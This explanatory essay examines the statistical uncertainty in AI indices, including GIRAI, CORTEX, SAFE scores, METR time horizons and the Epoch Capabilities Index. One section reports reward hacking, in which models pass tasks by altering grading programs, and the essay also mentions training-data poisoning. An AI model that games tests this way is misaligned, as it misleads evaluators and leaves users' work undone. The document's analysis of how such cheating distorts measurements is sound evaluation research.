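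The intervals also don't reflect errors in the inputs, because all 47 rankings use the same imputed values and the same coded answers. Palestine's interval of 97 to 108, for example, treats its eight imputed indicators as known. If a researcher overlooked a law, the mistake is in every ranking. The audit did recompute the main ranking with one indicator left out at a time. Removing the share of low-carbon electricity changed the ranking most, by a combined 34 places, which is surprising for an index of AI governance.

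Rank intervals can mislead when a reader compares two countries. Suppose country A ranks 3rd, 6th and 9th under three methods, while country B ranks 4th, 7th and 10th. Their intervals overlap almost completely, but A ranks higher under every method. Reporting the share of methods under which A beats B would show this directly. If A does better than B on every pillar, no choice of pillar weights can reverse their order.

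### Comparison with other indices

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is a standard guide to building country rankings. Its steps run from defining the concept, through handling missing data, rescaling and weighting, to testing how robust the result is. GIRAI follows much the same sequence, and the audit used an adapted version of the Joint Research Centre's software. The handbook also covers weighting by dividing a fixed budget of points among the components.

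The main difference concerns missing data. The OECD handbook covers several kinds of imputation, from a simple mean to multiple imputation, in which the analyst fills each gap many times with different plausible values and recomputes the index each time. The spread of the results shows how much uncertainty the gaps create. GIRAI fills each gap only once. With multiple imputation, Palestine's rank interval would also reflect uncertainty about the eight missing values. An earlier Joint Research Centre report (2005) listed data quality and the dropping of indicators among the topics for an uncertainty analysis. *Interval Based Composite Indicators* (Drago, 2017) goes further and proposes building the index itself from intervals.

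The OECD (2026) published its own AI index in February. It combines 28 indicators in five policy areas to measure how far member countries have put the OECD's recommendation on AI into practice. Like GIRAI's makers, the OECD imputes missing values, rescales the indicators and chooses weights. NRAT (2026), a Ukrainian repository of academic texts, reports that the index has results for 2023 and 2024, with comments on tests of reliability and sensitivity. Because the index covers only OECD members, a country's rank in it is not comparable with its rank among the 135 countries in GIRAI.

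The two indices also define success differently. The OECD measures progress on its own recommendation, including national AI capabilities. GIRAI is based on human rights and a UNESCO recommendation, and countries lose points for government misuse. A country can therefore score well on one index and badly on the other without an error in either. For this reason, a review by the Portulans Institute, *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025), describes how indicators are chosen, grouped and weighted in the main indices and deliberately omits the rankings.

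Some publishers express uncertainty only in words. Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026) scores France 88.8, the United States 88.7 and Norway 88.5, and warns readers to treat the three as a group because differences this small are not statistically significant. The warning is sensible, but without an interval readers can't tell whether a gap of two or five points would be significant. GIRAI, which measures something else, ranks Norway 1st, France 4th and the United States 27th.

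### From governance to risk

An index of key AI risk indicators would have to combine other kinds of figures, such as the rate of serious incidents, the share of developers that pass outside safety audits, and a measure of what AI can do. One such measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many tests on one scale. The choice of average would matter even more than it does for governance. Suppose three risk indicators with equal weights all stand at 50. If the danger from AI-assisted hacking rises to 80 while the other two fall to 35, the average is still 50. A government that watched only the average would miss the increased danger from hacking, so the index would have to show its components as well.

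*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) attempts to score risk for individual AI systems. It sorts more than 1,200 entries in the AI Incident Database into 29 groups of vulnerabilities and computes a score between 0 and 1 for each group in a given setting. For example, it gives training data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data from which a model learns, a score of 0.756 for a general-purpose public chatbot. This counts as "high" and has a standard deviation of 0.0116. The score is for an assumed typical chatbot, and nobody tested an actual system.

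The calculation begins with a likelihood $L$ and an impact $I$, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A curve turns their product into a severity:

$$U = 1 - e^{-kLI}$$

With $L = 0.8$, $I = 1$ and $k = 3$, the severity is 0.909. Severity gets 35% of the weight in the score, and the rest goes to five "modifiers" that describe the setting, such as how exposed the system is to the public and how much risk remains after safeguards. For this chatbot, the modifiers add about 0.438 to the score of every vulnerability, so even one with a likelihood of zero scores about 0.438.

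Muhammad and colleagues tested the scores with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws uncertain inputs at random. They let likelihood and impact vary by up to 10% either way and gave the modifiers standard deviations between 0.02 and 0.05. If the inputs vary independently, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.012 without any simulation. The simulation's figure of 0.0116 therefore mostly reflects how uncertain the researchers assumed the inputs were.

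The simulation held the weights, the constant $k$ and the formula fixed, so the standard deviation reflects only small changes in the inputs. Giving all six parts equal weight would lower the score from 0.756 to 0.710, a change of four standard deviations. Setting $k$ to 1 would lower the score to 0.630 and move the vulnerability from "high" to "moderate". Muhammad and colleagues say an organisation can adjust $k$ to suit its appetite for risk.

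Varying the likelihood by 10% is also too little for such an unreliable input. The likelihood rating depends on how often a type of failure appears in the AI Incident Database, so it partly measures what journalists notice. Training data poisoning is rated 4 out of 5 based on 31 incidents. Its true likelihood could be well above or below 4, because successful poisoning can go undetected and some reported cases may have done little damage. With a likelihood of 2, the score would be 0.682, which is again "moderate".

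A simulation also cannot detect an indicator that raises a score when it should lower it. In CORTEX, a system under stricter regulation gets a higher governance value, which raises its risk score. That makes some sense, because regulators are stricter about dangerous uses. But Muhammad and colleagues also assign high values to organisations whose AI management has passed outside audits. If passing such an audit raised an organisation's governance value from 0.75 to 0.95, its risk score would rise by 0.03, unless its value for remaining risk fell by the same amount.

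### When components err together

The small standard deviation in CORTEX also depends on the inputs varying independently. If they all rose and fell together, it would be more than twice as large. The general rule for a weighted sum of components $X_i$, with weights $w_i$, standard deviations $\sigma_i$ and correlations $\rho_{ij}$, is

$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\sum_i w_i X_i\Big) = \sum_i w_i^2\sigma_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} w_i w_j\,\rho_{ij}\,\sigma_i\sigma_j .$$

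The second part is zero when the errors are uncorrelated. Take five components with equal weights of 0.2, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. If their errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, and the average has a standard deviation of only 0.045. If each pair has a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 0.077, so a band that assumes independence should be about 1.7 times as wide. With perfect correlation, averaging doesn't help at all and the standard deviation stays at 0.1. (Where a model multiplies its factors instead of adding them, as some models of cyber risk do, correlation matters too.)

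Errors in a country index are likely to be correlated, because the same local researchers assess many topics. If they read the rules strictly, their country may lose points on all 17 policy topics, and averaging the topics will not remove the error. GIRAI's audit examined a different correlation, namely whether countries that score high on one indicator also score high on another. In the audit, a moderate correlation of this kind counts as desirable because it suggests that the indicators belong together.

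*Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov, 2026) measures the effect for the scores of individual AI systems. A SAFE score combines a model's accuracy, its robustness (how stable its predictions are when the inputs change) and its explainability (how much its predictions depend on known features). The score is a statistical composite that a company or regulator might compare with a threshold. It is not a legal finding, although the name "compliance score" suggests one.

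Testers usually compute all three components from the same test data. If the sample contains many easy cases by chance, several components can be too high at once. Sokolov and colleagues therefore use a paired bootstrap, computing all three components on the same 2,000 resamples to estimate how their errors are correlated. Resampling separately for each component would lose this information.

Simulations tested the paired method in nine situations where the true score was known. Its 95% intervals contained the true score between 94.1% and 97.1% of the time. Intervals that assumed independence contained it between 80.2% and 99.8% of the time. They were too narrow when the correlations were positive and wider than necessary when the correlations were negative.

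On real data the difference was sometimes negligible. Sokolov and colleagues scored two models that predict whether borrowers in a well-known German dataset will repay, using 300 test cases and four ways of combining the components. Assuming independence produced intervals that ranged from 3.1% too wide to 1.3% too narrow. The correlations were small or negative partly because of how the testers disturbed the inputs. For one of the models, the correlation between explainability and robustness was about 0.6 when the testers added random noise to the inputs and about −0.2 when they swapped high and low values. The correlation depends on the test as well as the AI system, so a figure from one test may not hold for another.

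The effect was larger when Sokolov and colleagues multiplied the scores of the two credit models, as if each were an agent in a chain. The combined score was 0.827, with a 95% interval from 0.787 to 0.867. Assuming that the models' errors were independent gave an interval from 0.796 to 0.857, which is 23.6% too narrow. The two models never worked together, and they shared all 300 test cases, so their errors had an unusually high correlation of 0.71. In a simulated pipeline where one program authorised an agent's actions and another checked them afterwards, the correlation was 0.31 and the interval that assumed independence was 11% too narrow.

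Such differences matter only near a threshold. Suppose a company must show that the chain of credit models scores above 0.79. The interval that assumes independence lies entirely above 0.79, so the chain passes. The correct interval includes 0.79, so the evidence doesn't show whether the chain scores above it. At a threshold of 0.75, the chain passes with either interval.

The choice of average made a much larger difference than the correlations did. With an ordinary average, one credit model scored 0.631, with an interval from 0.603 to 0.661. A geometric average gave 0.535 (0.492 to 0.567), and a quadratic average, which favours high values, gave 0.699 (0.678 to 0.725). None of these intervals overlap, although the model, the data and the three components were the same each time. Each interval covers only the sampling error under one formula, so a threshold such as 0.65 is meaningful only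 if the rule also specifies which average to use.

Sokolov and colleagues propose that a score come with a certificate, like the one that accompanies a calibrated measuring instrument. It would identify the model, test data and method, and give the score's components, their correlations and the uncertainty interval. It would also set a deadline for repeating the measurement, which in their example is 90 days after issue.

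## METR's time horizon and its error bars

METR states its results in hours of human work, which helps explain why its chart became so popular. A score of 71% on a programming test means little to someone who has not seen the test, but most people can picture a job that takes a programmer an afternoon. To convert test results into hours, METR has to know how long people take on each task and choose a formula linking that time to an AI model's chance of success. The times and the formula can both be wrong, and the published interval doesn't account for errors in either.

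### From test runs to hours

For most of 2026, METR used a suite of 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. It consists of 66 very short software tasks and, from two existing collections, 157 HCAST tasks and 5 RE-Bench research-engineering problems. None would take a person more than 30 hours.

METR times its tasks by paying professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete them as quickly as they can. These professionals have about five years' experience on average. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is 2 hours and the ordinary average is 2.5. METR estimates in its January note on the limits of the method that ordinary averages would make task times about 25% longer overall. If nobody has completed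 a task under timed conditions, a researcher usually estimates how long it would take.

The AI model then attempts every task several times, usually six to eight, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR's software fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$. The parameter $h$ determines where the curve crosses 50%, and $\beta$ determines how steeply it falls. The software finds the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It divides each task's weight by the square root of the size of its family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts four times as much as one unrelated task instead of 16 times as much.

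When $t$ equals $h$, the predicted chance is exactly one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. Solving the equation for other success rates gives

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}, \qquad t_{80\%} = h\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

For Claude Opus 4.6, $h$ is about 12 hours, or 720 minutes, and $\beta$ is about 0.6. Its 80% horizon is therefore 720 × 0.25^(1/0.6), or about 71 minutes, which is about a tenth of $h$. If $\beta$ were 1 and $h$ were the same, the 80% horizon would be three hours.

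Both horizons come from the same curve, so they are not independent findings. The Decoder noted that Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, and concluded that the new model was mainly better at longer tasks. That may be right, but METR points out that a two-parameter curve cannot fit the top and bottom of the data separately. If a model improves only on very long tasks, its curve becomes flatter, and its 80% horizon can fall even though it does no worse on short tasks.

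A 50% horizon is also an average over many tasks, so a model's chance of success on a particular task of that length can be far from even. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who gives the model the same kind of task every day could therefore see it succeed almost always or almost never.

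Some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, so a 99% horizon would be useful. METR says that measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, more than the whole suite contains. Almost all of those tasks would need to be free of faults. If 2% of them were impossible because of a mistake in the grading program, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

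### Resampling families, tasks and attempts

METR's bootstrap has three levels. The software draws about 80 task families at random, with replacement, from the original 80, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. Within each family it draws tasks in the same way, and within each task it draws attempts. It then refits the curve and records the new horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the published interval.

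Drawing whole families matters because similar tasks provide overlapping evidence. If the software drew tasks individually, it would treat 20 variations on one problem as 20 separate tests, and the interval would be too narrow. With 80 families, any one family is missing from about 37% of the resamples. If a model's high horizon depends on a few families of hard tasks, the horizon will drop in many resamples, and the interval will be wide.

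METR resamples separately for each model, so its intervals are a poor guide to which of two models is better. METR says the uncertainty about the difference between two models is somewhat smaller than their separate intervals suggest, because an unusually hard set of tasks would lower both models' horizons. The paired bootstrap that Sokolov and colleagues use for the components of an AI system's score would account for this. Even so, METR sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

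The bootstrap also treats the task families as a random sample from a larger population of tasks, but no such population exists in any precise sense. METR mostly builds tasks that current models cannot do but might be able to do in one or two years. It tries to make them equally fair to humans and AI models, but acknowledges that choosing tasks this way could introduce a bias, which resampling the same tasks cannot detect.

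### What METR found when it checked its own calculations

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve. Its software had used regularization, a technique that penalises extreme parameter values to avoid fitting noise. The software maximised ten times the measure of fit minus the square of the slope, which made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length and overstates the model's horizon. Weak models' horizons were understated. The correction reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The bootstrap could not have revealed the mistake, because it fitted every resample with the same faulty formula.

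The mistake prompted a wider check of the method. In its March analysis, METR estimated how much several other choices could change the results:

| Source of uncertainty | Estimated effect on 50% horizons | In the published interval? |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 in either direction | Yes |
| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models | No |
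| Leaving out public tasks | Usually 5–10% in either direction, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 | No |
| Noise in human times | Perhaps 30% lower for the best models, and anywhere from 0 to 60% lower | No |

The shape of the curve matters because AI models sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial. The logistic curve gives such failures almost no chance, and the fitting procedure penalises a failure ten times as heavily when the curve predicted 99.9% success as when it predicted 50%. To reduce the penalty, the software flattens the whole curve, which then crosses 50% at a longer task length.

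METR demonstrated the problem by changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. This strictly improved Opus 4.6's results, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. Headline horizons can therefore be too long partly because models make silly mistakes on short tasks.

METR also tried eleven other ways of fitting the data, and the resulting 50% horizons for Opus 4.6 differed by a factor of about 1.5. To compare the methods, it left out one family of tasks at a time and tested how well each curve predicted the missing results. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model predicted best, and it gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of a little over 8 hours instead of 12. This is a good reason to think the headline figure is too high, although the logistic curve METR normally uses predicted almost as well.

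METR also checked for contamination. The questions and solutions for 34 of the 228 tasks are public, so a model could have seen them in training. When METR left these tasks out, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86% of its attempts on four of the five RE-Bench tasks, where Opus 4.5 had succeeded in at most half.

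Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks showed no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench ones. The model also does well on other tasks that, like those in RE-Bench, involve making a program faster or more accurate. METR therefore suspects that the improvement is real and that the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimated horizon. If so, the longer horizon is valid for this suite, but nearly five of its twelve hours depend on a few problems of one kind.

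### Errors in the human times

METR was least sure about the noise in the human completion times. It estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of about three of the task's true length. Averaging several people's times reduces the error, but most of the longest tasks have no timed attempts, so their lengths are researchers' estimates, which are less accurate than a single timed attempt.

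This noise can bias horizons upward, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to include many whose times are too high. If a researcher estimates 20 hours for a task that would really take six, an AI model that completes it gets credit for a 20-hour task, which raises its horizon. As a simple test, METR capped all task times at eight hours. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by 10 to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours, so gross overestimates of the longest tasks cannot be the main reason for the high figures.

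A more ambitious test used SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Analysts cannot remove unknown errors from their data, but they can add more errors of the same kind and observe what happens. METR created 200 datasets with extra noise at each of several levels, refitted the curve to each, and estimated a trend of the form

$$H(\lambda) = H_{\text{obs}}\, e^{g\lambda}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the amount of noise added, as a multiple of the variance METR believes is already in the data, and $g$ is the rate at which the horizon grows with $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0$, the formula gives the observed horizon. Setting $\lambda = -1$ extends the trend backwards to data with no noise. For Opus 4.6, adding as much noise as METR thinks is already there would raise the horizon from 12 hours to about 19 on this trend. Removing the existing noise would divide the 12 hours by the same factor, giving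 7 hours 38 minutes.

The weakness of SIMEX is that nobody can observe the horizon at negative values of $\lambda$. The trend for positive values was also very uncertain. When METR added as much noise as it believed was already there, the horizon sometimes didn't change and sometimes rose by 150%. METR warns against relying on the exact results. It is somewhat reassuring that the correction brought different methods closer together. Four curves gave corrected horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. Without the public tasks, the curves gave about 5 hours 10 minutes to 5 hours 35 minutes, close to the bottom of the published interval.

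Most of these METR checks suggest that the true value is more likely to be below 12 hours than above, at least for Opus 4.6 on this kind of task. A reader who sees the long upper arm on the error bar may assume the opposite.

When METR estimates how long tasks take people, it ignores failed attempts, which probably lowers the horizons. ErnestScribbler's November re-analysis included them, which raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. The reason to include them is that if someone works on a task for five hours and gives up, the task probably takes more than five hours. METR had already replied to this objection that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, so treating their time as a minimum would make the task look longer than it is. The right correction is probably somewhere between zero and ErnestScribbler's figures, and it could offset much of the reduction from SIMEX.

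### Why the band widens for the best models

A test can measure a model's limit only if it includes tasks that the model usually fails. As models improve, fewer such tasks remain, and the test approaches saturation, where it can no longer measure their limits. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from roughly 5 hours to 66. The central estimate is 2.4 times the lower end, and the upper end is 5.5 times the central estimate. The suite contains many tasks of an hour or less, which Opus 4.6 usually completes, so many results would conflict with a very low horizon. Far fewer would conflict with a very high one. Even at 30 hours, beyond the longest task in the suite, a curve with $h = 12$ and a slope of 0.6 predicts success 37% of the time, so METR never observes the part of the curve where success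 becomes rare. If a resample leaves out a few of the hardest tasks, the fitted curve may not fall to 50% until far beyond the longest task.

Critics often point out that METR's suite has few long tasks, though some misstate the problem. The Decoder reported that the test "only covers 14 samples", but the suite had about 170 tasks at the time, so the figure must refer to part of it. METR acknowledged in its January note that the suite's size was originally adequate but was becoming a problem because there were too few tasks longer than two hours.

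Another complaint is that readers rarely see the intervals. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) points out that readers have to hover over the dot for Opus 4.6 on METR's website to see its range of 5 to 66 hours. The dot alone looks like strong evidence of acceleration, since it is twice as high as the dot for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether the acceleration is real or a statistical accident. METR's staff didn't dispute this, and David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

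The notice about measurements above 16 hours is easier to find because METR prints it on the chart page, but most copies of the chart on social media probably leave it out.

### When an AI model cheats on the test

Another problem is reward hacking, in which a model passes without doing the task, for example by altering the program that grades it. METR uses AI models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs. Several people then review each flagged run and decide whether to change its score.

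In June 2026, METR put the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the model's cheating. METR did not consider these figures robust.

An invented example shows how the range can become so large. Suppose a model makes six attempts at a 20-hour task. It passes two honestly, fails one and cheats on three. If METR counts cheating as failure, the success rate is 33%. If it excludes the runs with cheating, the rate is two out of three, or 67%, and if it counts them as passes, the rate is 83%. The first rate is below 50% at 20 hours. The other two are well above it, so the curve crosses 50% beyond the longest available tasks, at a point that depends mostly on the formula.

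The best rule depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone who plans to give the model real work should count cheating as failure, because the work remains undone. Someone worried about what the model could do if it tried may find the resulting estimate too low, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Leaving out the suspicious runs assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the others, which is doubtful if it tends to cheat when a task is hard. Counting cheating as success is hard to defend as a measure of skill at the intended task, but it shows how much the result depends on the reviewers.

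A bootstrap interval around any of the three figures would not include this uncertainty, because the resampling starts after the reviewers have decided the scores. The two higher figures are also far above 16 hours, the level beyond which METR already considered its measurements unreliable.

### Whether the tasks resemble real work

The most fundamental criticism is that METR's tasks are too artificial for their length to mean much. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. He cites differences that METR itself had listed between its tasks and ordinary work: a program can grade every task, none involves other people or AI agents, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. He also objects that the human completion times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers.

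METR agrees with much of this. It says that AI models did worse on "messier" tasks in its original study, and that their performance fell substantially in later work when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. It also says that the professionals in its human sample lacked the background knowledge an employee would have, so they probably took longer than an expert would on the job. An AI with a two-hour horizon is therefore closer to replacing two hours of a new freelancer's time than two hours of an experienced engineer's.

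Data from inside AI companies give some idea of the gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

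Naam uses these data and similar data from Google to estimate the length of task that agents complete successfully 80% of the time. He gets 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google. He estimates that METR's method would give a figure 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

Those ratios compare real tasks with a projection, because Naam predicts the METR horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of using METR's own measurements. Part of the gap also comes from which people are timed. Naam acknowledges that a specialist may finish a task up to ten times faster than METR's professionals, which would leave a factor of three or four unexplained. The data still support his main claim about the level of the horizons, that a horizon of many hours on METR's suite does not mean an AI company can hand research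 tasks of that length to AI.

They are weaker evidence for Witkin's claim that the chart shows hardly anything. Success on OpenAI's own tasks at least doubled in seven months, so progress was not confined to artificial tests. METR has also found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels.

METR responded to the problem of realism partly by building a new task suite, which adds much longer tasks and some that require judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents the new results. It includes robustness checks and appendices on estimating task difficulty and on diagnostics for the time horizon. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, while models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. In METR's tests, models also did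 worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has studied AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests but said much more work is needed. Kinniment and colleagues also say in the title of their update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Longer tasks let METR observe failures again, which should help constrain the upper end of the interval. But METR also has to rely more on estimates of how long humans take, since few people will spend weeks on a test. In its March analysis, METR put the typical error of an estimate at 1.05 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.78 for one timed attempt and 0.45 for the average of three. A new suite with longer tasks could therefore narrow the bootstrap intervals while increasing errors that those intervals leave out.

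### Why the doubling time is firmer than the hours

METR's chart is best known for its trend: how quickly the time horizon doubles. METR estimates this by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each model's horizon,

$$\log_2 h_i = a + b\,x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the date on which model $i$ came out. The doubling time is $1/b$. If METR's human times are all twice too long, every horizon is also twice too long. This adds 1 to every value of $\log_2 h_i$, which raises the whole line without changing its slope. The levels are then wrong by a factor of two and the doubling time is exactly right.

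In ErnestScribbler's tests on METR's data, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, including the one with a systematic error that moved horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR similarly says that the slope of the long-run trend mattered more than any model's exact horizon. For example, it makes little difference to the trend whether GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had a horizon of half a second or three seconds.

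The argument depends on the error being about the same for short and long tasks. Suppose METR's times are right for short tasks but 2.3 times too long for the longest ones. METR's task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. The error would account for 1.2 of those doublings, so it would change the estimated doubling time over the whole range by about a tenth. The error would matter more over a shorter period. If horizons appeared to rise from 10 minutes to 10 hours 40 minutes in two years, that would be six doublings, one every four months. Correcting the long tasks would leave 4.8 doublings, one every five months.

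Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, raised this concern about the apparent acceleration in horizon growth in 2025. If METR has systematically misjudged the length of the long tasks that nobody completed under timed conditions, it may also have misjudged the acceleration. ErnestScribbler identifies a possible bias in the other direction. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals, their quick times would make those tasks look too short, and progress would be faster than the chart shows. He could not test this with the public data and has asked METR for the information.

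The choice of starting date has a much larger effect than any of these errors. In its January 2026 release, METR put the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The horizon grows about 3.6-fold in a year at the 196-day rate and about 17-fold at the 89-day rate. The doubling "every four months" that Newsroom America attributes to the original chart is close to the figure for the period since 2023, while METR's January note gives six to seven months for the long-run trend. A doubling time should therefore be reported with the period it covers, just as a horizon should be reported with its success rate.

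Even an accurate doubling time may not measure how quickly AI is improving. AI that improved at a steady rate would seem to speed up as its horizon passed through the flat stretch that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, and then slow down. The best models passed through most of that range between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, and December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 reached about 40. Some of the faster growth since 2023 may therefore come from using human time as the scale. Fithian's own estimates, which allow for the flat stretch, predicted held-out results better than METR's. He recommends reading any time horizon alongside plots that show how well human time matches difficulty for AI.

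## METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models are improving

A time horizon becomes hard to measure once models pass most of the available tasks. Ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for comparing models, have the same problem. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that they tend to saturate within one to three years, so a single benchmark rarely covers models of very different ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index puts results from many benchmarks on one scale so that such models can be compared. In November 2026 METR used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate how much faster the company's models were improving.

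### How the index links benchmarks

The index draws on 41 benchmarks, and most models have taken only some of them. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which comes from item response theory, a branch of statistics that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Every model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and every benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a steepness $a_b$. The expected score is

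$$s_{mb} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%.

The formula can compare models that have no test in common. For example, suppose an old benchmark and a new, harder one both have a steepness of 1. On the old benchmark, model A scores 50% and model B scores 88%, which puts B about 2 units above A, because ln(0.88/0.12) is about 2. On the new benchmark, B scores 12% and model C scores 50%, so C is about 2 units above B and about 4 units above A.

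The comparison between A and C depends entirely on B. If testers run B on the old benchmark again and it scores 95%, B's lead over A grows to 2.9 units and C's lead over A grows to 4.9, almost a quarter more than before, even though neither A nor C was tested again. The real index has many such links and estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, so one changed result usually matters less. But a new model, a new benchmark or a corrected score can still shift the scores of old models, so a value should be quoted with the date of the edition it came from.

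The index's units have no natural meaning, so Epoch AI also publishes curves that convert an index score into expected results on each benchmark. In Epoch's data, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano has an index score of 138.8 and solved 8% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5 mini has an index score of 142.0 and solved 19%. GPT-5 mini scored 78% on an easier set of competition problems.

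Analysts usually compute an interval for a score like this with a bootstrap, refitting every capability and difficulty on each resample of the benchmark results. In one edition of the index, Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.99, with an interval from 151.54 to 158.38. The interval extends nearly twice as far above the score as below it, probably for the same reason as in METR's intervals for strong models. This kind of bootstrap assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at writing would get a score in between, and the interval wouldn't show the imbalance.

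### How METR arrived at 1.9

Anthropic adapted Epoch's method. According to *Epoch AI*, an online reference page about the organisation, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks with the public ones (there are few models like B in the example), so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

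METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks and included about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

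The estimate compares two slopes. If the scores of Anthropic's models rose by $b_1$ points a year before October 2025 and by $b_2$ points a year afterwards, the acceleration is

$$r = \frac{b_2}{b_1} \approx 1.9.$$

The arbitrary units cancel out in a ratio, so doubling every score would double both slopes and leave $r$ unchanged. The ratio is still misleading if a point near the top of the scale represents more or less progress than a point lower down, which is the objection Fithian raised about measuring difficulty in human time.

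The ratio also depends as much on the earlier growth rate as on the later one. Suppose scores rose by 14 points a year in the earlier period and 26.6 in the later one. The ratio is then 1.9. If the real earlier rate was 18 points, because the index had underrated some models released toward the end of that period, the ratio falls to about 1.5. METR lists an unusually low early growth rate at Anthropic among the reasons its estimate may be too high.

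Reports of the assessment contain several ranges, which are easy to confuse:

| Figure | What it represents |
|---|---|
| 1.9 (1.5–2.8) | Ratio of the two slopes for Anthropic's models, with a 95% confidence interval |
| 1.1–2.9 | Results under METR's alternative choices of analysis |
| 1.4 | Result when METR included models from all developers |
| About 2 (1.3–3) | METR's overall judgment about progress on well-specified tasks |

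The confidence interval seems to rule out a small acceleration, but the alternative analyses do not. A figure of 1.1 would mean that Anthropic's models are improving only 10% faster than before. The figure of 1.4 also lies outside the interval, so deciding which companies' models to include can matter more than all the uncertainty the interval covers.

According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations for the figure of 1.4. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, in which case 1.9 is too high, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog analysis of an earlier Anthropic model, suggests almost the opposite of the second explanation, that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its own internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores compared with Epoch's.

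The range from 1.3 to 3 is a judgment with no stated probability. METR wrote that it "would not be surprised" by a true value close to either end. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes the central estimate of about 2 to most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment. The judgment covers only clearly specified tasks, and METR is less certain how far the acceleration extends to broader work. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own findings, because progress may have been slower where correct answers are harder to verify.

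### The choice of October 2025

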